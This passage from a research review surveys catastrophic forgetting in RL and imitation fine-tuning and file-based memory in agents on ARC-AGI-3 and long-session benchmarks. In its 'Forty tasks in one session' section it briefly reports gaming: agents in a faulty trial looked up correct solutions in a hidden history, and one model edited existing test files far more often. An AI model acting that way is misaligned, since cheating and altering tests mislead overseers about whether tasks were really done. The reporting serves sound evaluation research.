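The model trained by imitation learned every task well and then forgot it. The other two models did worse on a task just after training on it than before the sequence began. By the time they reached later tasks, they had lost much of their pretrained skill at them, so GRPO had few successes to learn from. This is the forgetting of pretrained capabilities described earlier, and the usual forgetting score misses much of it.

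Hu and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary. Their evidence for LoRA is weaker than it looks, because they used the same learning rate for training all the weights as for LoRA, and a lower one might have done less damage.

They also found that a low rank isn't essential for limiting forgetting. LoRA with a rank of 512 forgot only 0.6 points, although its updates had nearly the same average effective rank as those of full training. Full training changed some layers much more than others, which they consider the likely cause of its forgetting. By one measure, its changes were also about ten times as large overall, which may explain the forgetting equally well.

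They attribute the large model's advantage to less overlap between tasks. Such overlap caused the forgetting in the doorway game. A network with billions of weights can change in many more directions without affecting old skills. They estimated how strongly updates for a new task affected the weights that mattered for pretrained skills, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

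### Robot models trained by imitation

Two other studies confirm that imitation causes much more forgetting, even in large pretrained models. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two robot models, Pi0 and GR00T, on sequences of ten LIBERO tasks. In one sequence, plain fine-tuning reduced success on old tasks by an average of 70 points for Pi0 and 75 for GR00T. EWC hardly helped. Replaying 20% of the old data reduced this drop to less than 1 point for both models.

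The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title therefore depends on replay. With 2% of the old data available for replay, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all the models forgot almost everything.

The pretrained model also kept more of what it needed to relearn an old task. Liu and colleagues retrained Pi0 on an old task, starting with the vision and language part of the network as it was after training on the next task. Pi0 regained its best score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%.

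*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, by Zhu, Hong and colleagues, used physical robot arms. The tasks included hanging a cup, pressing a button and folding a towel, and the robot got partial credit for completing some steps. The researchers trained all 2.7 billion parameters of the π0.5 model.

| Training | Five one-arm tasks | Five two-arm tasks |
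|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Joint training | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Replay did better than joint training, which is surprising because both had the same total number of training steps. On the one-arm tasks, most of the difference comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. The experiments also used only one random seed, so replay's lead over joint training is much less certain than its lead over plain fine-tuning.

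A fifth of each training run's batches came from old demonstrations. Reducing this share to a twentieth brought back 21 points of forgetting, while raising it to half prevented forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. Buffer size mattered less, as a buffer a tenth of the normal size, or 2% of one task's demonstrations, still prevented forgetting on average.

Zhu and colleagues also had to keep the scale of the robot's movements fixed. Training programs usually rescale movements to a standard range, and if the scaling differs between tasks, the same network output moves the arm by different amounts. Using the first task's scale throughout worked best.

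When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, practising with one arm damaged the skills that needed both. Limiting this damage required increasing the share of replay to 30% and replaying two-arm examples twice as often. Forgetting at the end then averaged 2.7 points.

They criticise simulated benchmarks because the tasks are very similar and may also have been in the model's pretraining data. This is a fair objection to the LIBERO results. But their own experiments used only imitation learning, so they don't show whether a model trained with reinforcement learning would forget on real robots.

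### "RL Forgets!"

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to studies of models that answer questions about images. They built a more varied sequence of five tasks from recent datasets: medical images, finding a path through a map, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters on this sequence.

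The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits changes at the level of whole answers instead of single words or symbols. CPO is the researchers' method. Forgetting is calculated from the scores they reported, using the earlier formula. The last column shows the average score on 11 tests of other abilities, which was 59.5% before training.

| Method | Just after each task | Final average | Forgetting (points) | Other abilities |
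|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on drift | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8.2 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 3.0 | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, as RL's Razor would predict, but it was far from immune. (The comparison isn't quite even, since the supervised models answered directly and the others reasoned first.)

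The map task accounted for more than half of the forgetting with both GRPO and GSPO. With GSPO, its accuracy was 86% just after the model trained on it, 60% after the geometry stage and 43% at the end. An answer counted only if every step of the path was correct, which exaggerates small losses in per-step accuracy. On a ten-step path, a fall from 98.5% to 92% accuracy per step reduces the share of fully correct paths from 86% to 43%.

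### Where to measure drift

GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the old policy, but it measures this drift on the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that it should be measured on the old tasks, where the forgetting happens. In the doorway game, for example, changing w2 has no effect in level 2, so a penalty measured there would be zero however much the change damaged level 1. Kickstarting failed to protect distant levels for the same reason.

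They also prove a limit on forgetting:

loss on the old task ≤ reward range × √(answer length × average drift / 2)

Here the drift is the KL divergence per word or symbol on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the drift is 0.0002, the old score can fall by at most 0.1 for answers of 100 symbols and by at most 0.45 for answers of 2,048 symbols. The formula therefore guarantees little for long answers.

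This doesn't refute RL's Razor. Shenfeld and colleagues used drift on the new task to predict forgetting and trained their models without a drift penalty. Their rule may work well for comparing methods on one task but fail to predict how much forgetting a very different task will cause.

CPO (continual policy optimization) doesn't need old data. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most, 2.5% of each matrix in the larger models, and adds them to a protected set. Later training minimises

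loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × average absolute change in the protected weights

CPO resembles EWC, but it estimates a weight's importance from how far the weight moved, which takes less computation. Protecting randomly chosen weights barely improved on GSPO. Protecting the important weights with a squared penalty, as in EWC, raised the final average only to 57.4%. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes, and these can add up over several tasks.

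The gain was similar for the 8-billion-parameter model but smaller for the 2-billion-parameter model, whose final accuracy on the map task was only 24%. *RL Forgets!* didn't compare CPO with replay, so it doesn't show whether CPO is better than returning to old tasks.

### Why little forgetting isn't enough

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning on five sequences of reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. One sequence had ten algorithmic puzzles, such as measuring out water with jugs. Sequential training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points, but its final score was only 88% of the score from joint training.

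To explain the gap, they split the final average into four parts. For T tasks,

final average = starting average + (T − 1)/T × forward transfer + learning gain + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

Forward transfer is the gain on a task before its own stage, and the learning gain is the gain during that stage. Suppose a model starts with an average of 30% on five tasks, with a forward transfer of 5 points, a learning gain of 20 and a backward transfer of −2.5. Both transfer figures are averages over four tasks, so they add 4 and −2 points to the five-task average, which ends at 30 + 4 + 20 − 2 = 52%. If joint training reaches 59%, preventing all forgetting would close only 2 points of the 7-point gap.

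The model probably forgot little because the tasks had much in common. In the algorithmic sequence, 82% of task pairs pushed the weights in broadly compatible directions. The model got better at the jugs puzzle before it trained on that puzzle, and improved again while it trained on later tasks.

The researchers then mixed old problems into later training and had the current model attempt them again. They chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, and kept the total number of attempts the same. The average final score rose to 103% of the joint training score. Surprisingly, the gain came from better learning of current and future tasks rather than from less forgetting, and backward transfer became slightly worse.

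Replaying answers from an earlier policy did not help. In the algorithmic sequence, the final average was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with the old answers and 63.3% with fresh ones. Averaged over the five sequences, EWC reached 87% of the joint score, while two methods that reset parts of the network reached 78% and 29%. A penalty on drift reduced forgetting but also slowed learning, and its overall score was 95%.

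### Forgetting within a single task

A model can forget even when its task never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that practised a fixed set of problems in random order. Once a model solves a problem in every attempt, GRPO gets no signal from it, so other problems determine how the weights change. The model may then start failing the solved problem, which brings the signal back. But if its success rate on that problem falls to zero, the signal disappears again and the model may never recover.

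An average success rate can hide losses on individual problems. If success on one problem rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while success on another falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the average still rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues therefore measure unrecovered loss, which is how far the current success rate on each problem is below the best so far, averaged over all problems. In this example it is 0.15.

In one experiment, models received supervised training on successful answers collected from reinforcement learning runs, either in their original order or shuffled. Only the order of the data differed. In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order caused more unrecovered loss. For one model trained on mathematics, this loss was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 after shuffling. But the original order also led to higher peak scores, and to a better final score in two of the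 six cases.

Replaying earlier successes reduced the unrecovered loss in all six cases. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose in all six, but their single-attempt success rate improved in only three. Shen and colleagues report that, in reinforcement learning itself, replay reduced forgetting and gave similar or better final scores.

This seems to conflict with *Beyond Forgetting*, where reusing old answers failed. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues trained the model to copy past successes in addition to its normal practice, while *Beyond Forgetting* replaced fresh attempts with old ones.

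### Why the results differ

Task variety probably explains part of the disagreement. Putting a bowl on a plate from five starting places requires much the same skill each time, while reading a medical image has little in common with finding a path. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) also found forgetting in reinforcement learning when tasks differed strongly. But none of these studies changed only the variety of the tasks, so the exact effect of variety is unknown.

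LoRA may matter just as much. Hu and colleagues found little forgetting with LoRA but a lot when they trained all the weights. *RL Forgets!* also trained all the weights, so its results don't contradict theirs. Repeating its five tasks with LoRA would help test this.

The amount of training on each task also varied. The ten-puzzle sequence allowed 50 updates per task, while *RL Forgets!* used 600 for most tasks on its smaller models. More updates give the weights more time to drift, and Shen and colleagues found that this can matter even without a task boundary. But the 30-task robot sequence was also long, and its model forgot little.

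Model size is a weaker explanation, at least above a few billion parameters. In *RL Forgets!*, forgetting with GRPO fell only from 14.5 points for the smallest model to 13.6 for the middle one and 11.9 for the largest, which also had less training. The robot model that hardly forgot had 7 billion parameters, fewer than the largest of these.

A low success rate can exaggerate forgetting, as Pi0's quick relearning showed, but accuracy can also understate it. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) found that models could keep giving correct answers while relying on different evidence, such as the text of a question instead of the image.

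### Training on locked levels

For a pretrained model that sometimes clears the new level, GRPO with LoRA and no added method to prevent forgetting is a sensible starting point. The trainer should still test every old level after each stage, and test later levels by starting from saved games. If the levels differ a lot, it makes sense to reserve some practice for old ones from the start. In that practice, the model should play the old levels with its current policy rather than only train on stored attempts.

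If the model never clears the new level, GRPO has no successes to learn from, and the trainer may need to start with demonstrations. These should include some from old levels, because *TSRL* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning may not fully undo forgetting caused by an initial supervised phase. In the real-robot experiments, using old demonstrations for about a fifth of the batches worked well.

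## Carrying notes and code from level to level without retraining

A large pretrained model can also learn a game without changing its weights, by saving notes and programs in files that it can open again in later levels. Because the weights stay fixed, learning level 2 can't overwrite what they encode about level 1. But the agent can still fail if it never saved something it needs, can't find it again, or relies on a note that is no longer true.

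These agents depend heavily on their harness, the software that gives a model its tools, stores its files and controls how much of its history the model receives at each turn.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but gets no explanation of the actions, the colours or the goal. Clearing a level loads the next one, with a new layout, often new objects and sometimes a new winning condition. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned so far.

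The score for each level compares the agent with people playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure is the upper median, so if five people clear a level, it is the third-lowest number of actions. In ARC Prize's example, a person takes 10 actions to clear a level. An agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The level score can't exceed 115%, however few actions the agent takes. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can think and run programs without lowering its score.

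Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on level 1 and matches the human on the other levels scores 95%. If the slower level is level 5 instead, the agent scores 75%.

In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed its history when it grew too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with a harness that carried forward the notes the model selected. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness.

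Smaller systems also use files in this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent that runs on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts.

### Tracing what an agent keeps

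Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied what happens to such files when the level changes. Their agent works as follows:

1. The harness adds every action and the resulting board to a log.
2. The model learns where the log is but doesn't see the board directly. It writes and runs Python scripts to work out the state of the game.
3. It saves what it has learned as scripts and text notes, and writes a plan of actions.
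4. The harness carries out the plan and calls the model again. If the agent clears a level, the harness discards the rest of the plan.

An earlier version of the agent kept only text summaries. It guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as true from then on. A rule written as code is easier to check because the agent can run the code on the recorded actions and compare the predictions with what happened.

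The researchers ran the agent seven times on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels. The last column of the table covers only scripts written in levels that the agent later cleared.

| Run | Model | Score | Levels cleared | Scripts written | Scripts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.7 | 46.82% | 116 | 898 | 88% |
| 2 | Opus 5 | 98.33% | 181 | 675 | 73% |
| 3 | Opus 5 | 96.87% | 179 | 680 | 60% |
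| 4 | Opus 5 | 99.95% | 183 | 734 | 74% |
| 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.39% | 42 | 1,274 | 84% |
| 6 | Qwen3.8-27B | 6.78% | 36 | 477 | 93% |
| 7 | Qwen3.8-27B | 6.84% | 34 | 169 | 100% |

The runs also differed in their prompts and settings, so they aren't a controlled comparison of models. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation warns against using scores on them to measure progress. The runs are still good evidence of how an agent manages its files.

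Of the 2,319 scripts the agent wrote before a change of level, it abandoned 74%, rewrote 23% as new versions, and imported or copied from the remaining 3%. Scripts used other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these uses were across levels. The agent also copied single functions from one level to another in 72 cases. Only the Opus 5 runs used scripts or copied functions across levels.

The scripts were hard to reuse because they mixed the rules of the game with facts about one level. In the game sp80, for example, the script for level 5 first set the board to 19 rows and 19 columns. Level 6 had a different board, so the script was wrong from the start. Rewriting let the agent separate the rules from the level's details. When it rewrote its simulator for level 6 of another game, it kept five functions that described the rules and replaced four that described the pieces, the layout and the winning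 condition.

The agent never removed a false claim from its notes. In one game, it assumed that the player occupied two cells, then added a "correction" saying it occupied one, and 80 actions later went back to two. Both claims stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, and neither was marked as withdrawn. The agent coped because it could check the log.

### When a fixed value goes out of date

The most damaging error was a value that was true in one level and false in the next. The agent can't detect such an error from the log in advance, because everything recorded so far is consistent with the value.

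In the game m0r0, the action that brings two markers together in level 4 drives them apart in level 5, and the direction reverses again in level 6. In all three Opus 5 runs, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. In two of them, it then made the direction a parameter that it had to supply each time it ran the script. When it reached level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it changed the stored value to the correct one for level 5. That value was wrong for level 6, so the agent repeated its mistake there.

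Suppose a person needs 20 actions to clear level 6. An agent that uses two extra actions to test the direction scores (20/22)², or 83%. One that wastes 20 actions on a plan for the wrong direction scores 25%. But an agent that stores ten values as parameters and uses two actions to test each one also scores 25%. It therefore helps to know which values are likely to change, but the agent may learn this only after one has changed.

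A parameter's default value can also go out of date. In one Qwen run, a script for the game tu93 took the distance moved per step as a parameter, with a default of 2. A new level with a different distance could have made that default wrong without causing an error message. The agent then made the script less adaptable by rewriting it for level 3 with fixed distances.

### Selective forgetting

Wu and colleagues call this forgetting selective rather than catastrophic. The agent discards scripts it wrote, but the harness keeps the whole log, so the evidence is never lost. If the agent discards something useful, it has to work it out again from the log, which takes time but no actions in the game. An agent that has overwritten its weights may have no record from which to recover what it lost.

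This is a reasonable description of the files, but it doesn't show that the agent could still play the old levels. The game never returns to a cleared level, so backward transfer is undefined. The study provides the diagonal of the evaluation table described earlier, but not the last row. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that the restart action restarts only the current level, so it can't be used to retest earlier ones.

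Reloading the old levels unchanged would also be a poor test, because an agent with a complete log could repeat its own moves without knowing any of the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by repeating recorded human moves. A better test would change the layout of an old level but keep its rules.

### Tests that return to old tasks

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) retests agents on unchanged office and computer tasks as their harness grows. It has 802 tasks in 17 sequences of three to six stages. At each stage, the agent gets more tools, written procedures called skills, or specialist agents to which it can delegate work. Nothing is removed, so the agent always has what it needs for the old tasks.

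In one version of the test, the agent started every stage with the same weights and no memory of earlier tasks, yet its performance on old tasks still fell. Ke and colleagues report headline drops of 12.1% as tools were added, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents. These figures aren't a reliable ranking, because the detailed results describe forgetting with skills as mild and smaller than with tools. But they show that an agent can get worse at a task even when its weights and notes haven't changed. In a game, a new item in level 6 could have the same effect if it distracts the agent from the familiar item it needs in level 1.

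A larger set of tools can help. On the office tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 30.2% of the time with the full set and 26.0% with only the tools each task required. Extra tools may offer other ways to solve a problem, though adding more can disrupt a solution that used to work.

In the other version, agents keep what they learned in earlier stages. The best memory method raised success on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but on the computer tasks most methods did no better than an agent without memory. Two methods that rewrite the agent's instructions or code improved performance on old tasks but had forward transfer of −28.5% and −11.1% on new computer tasks. Stability and plasticity can therefore conflict even when the weights don't change.

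*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the choice of task sequence. In some of its sequences, later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while the ordinary sequences don't guarantee such reuse. The benchmark also includes a second pass and tests on held-out tasks. Memory designs that performed similarly on the ordinary sequences differed more clearly on the sequences built for reuse. On ordinary and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

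If the levels build on each other, a good result may show that a game-playing agent can reuse what it knows, but it doesn't show that the agent will ignore its notes when a level has nothing in common with the earlier ones.

### Forty tasks in one session

Researchers usually clear an agent's conversation and files between tests. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) kept them while an agent worked through up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks in a single session. The assistant tasks came from GAIA2, which simulates a phone with email, a calendar and contacts, and the programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. Each agent also did every task in a fresh session for comparison.

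Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual success rates, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's rate fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. All three wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. They may have been working more efficiently, since an agent that already knows a program's files has less to explore. But DeepSeek v4 Pro also made broad changes too early and edited existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions.

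One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script worked for that task, then stayed in the folder for later ones. Across all three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a script with a fixed limit can easily miss contacts. The fixed direction in m0r0 was the same kind of error.

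All three models did worse on the programming tasks when they could see more of their history, with space for a million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 200,000. DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points below its score in fresh sessions. On the assistant tasks, a much smaller space forced the models to summarise constantly and also lowered performance.

Agents can also carry cheats forward. In a faulty trial run that the researchers excluded, agents discovered in early tasks that they could look up the correct solutions in a hidden history. By the third task, they succeeded every time. The fault never showed in fresh sessions, because each agent lost what it had discovered.

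### Training an agent to use its history

Froger and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters to work in long sessions. The weights changed during this training but stayed fixed in the tests. Each training example started from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, in which only about a quarter of the tasks had succeeded. The model continued the session with six more tasks, eight times over, and learned from the results with a method similar to GRPO. The reward for each task except the last was

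reward = 0.85 × result of this task + 0.15 × average result of the later tasks

A task that succeeds with a result of 1 but leaves behind a faulty script gets a reward of 0.91 if the later tasks average 0.4, and 0.97 if they average 0.8. The model therefore has a small incentive to leave useful files.

The training used only assistant tasks. The table shows success rates on the programming tasks, which the model had not practised.

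| Training | Fresh sessions | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks after a saved session | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no saved session | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a saved session | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Practice on single tasks didn't help in long sessions. Most of the improvement came from practising with a long, messy history. The difference between 41.3% and 42.0% is well within the margin of error. Practising several tasks in a row affected efficiency more clearly. Across the three test sets, the fully trained model wrote 21% to 41% less than the model trained on single tasks after a saved session.

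In long sessions, the fully trained model also spent more turns testing its work, about 2.7 per programming task compared with 1.1 before training. These results come from one model, but they suggest that training can teach an agent to check what it carries forward.

### What disappears and what comes back

Fixed weights remove the most direct causes of forgetting and loss of plasticity. The agent doesn't overwrite old skills, its units don't become inactive, and it needs no replay to protect its weights. It can undo a change to its notes or code by restoring an earlier file. But however good its notes are, it can't acquire a skill that the model can't carry out from instructions or code.

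Stale notes can cause problems much like those of stale experience in a replay buffer. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that when a new task closely resembles one in memory, agents tend to produce a very similar answer. A mistake in the stored example can therefore spread to later tasks. Even a correct example can mislead the agent if the new task differs in an important detail.

Interference returns when the agent retrieves a skill stored for a different family of tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on a sequence of code repairs from several task families, keeping the stored skills fixed and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that was useful in its own family improved or harmed overall performance. The remedy was to retrieve each skill only for tasks in its own family, much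 as a separate output head protects each task in a neural network.

An agent could avoid retrieval by keeping its entire history in context. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), this approach did better than several dedicated memory systems. The benchmark's tasks share a hidden structure that the agent can discover, so old experience is more likely to be relevant. Old experience helps less in ordinary tasks, and a long history can distract the agent. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the million-token sessions.

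### Setting up the files

For a game with locked levels, it makes sense to keep a complete log that the agent can read but not edit. The agent can store general rules separately from facts about each level. Scripts should take any value that may change between levels as a required argument. When the agent finds a false note, it should mark the note as withdrawn and record the level where it was false, because the claim may be true again later.

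At the end of the run, the trainer can test retention by giving three copies of the agent altered versions of old levels. One copy should start with the agent's final files, another with the files it had just after clearing the level, and the third with an empty folder. If the copy with the older files does best, the later notes are hurting performance. If the copy with the empty folder does just as well as the others, the files aren't helping on that level.
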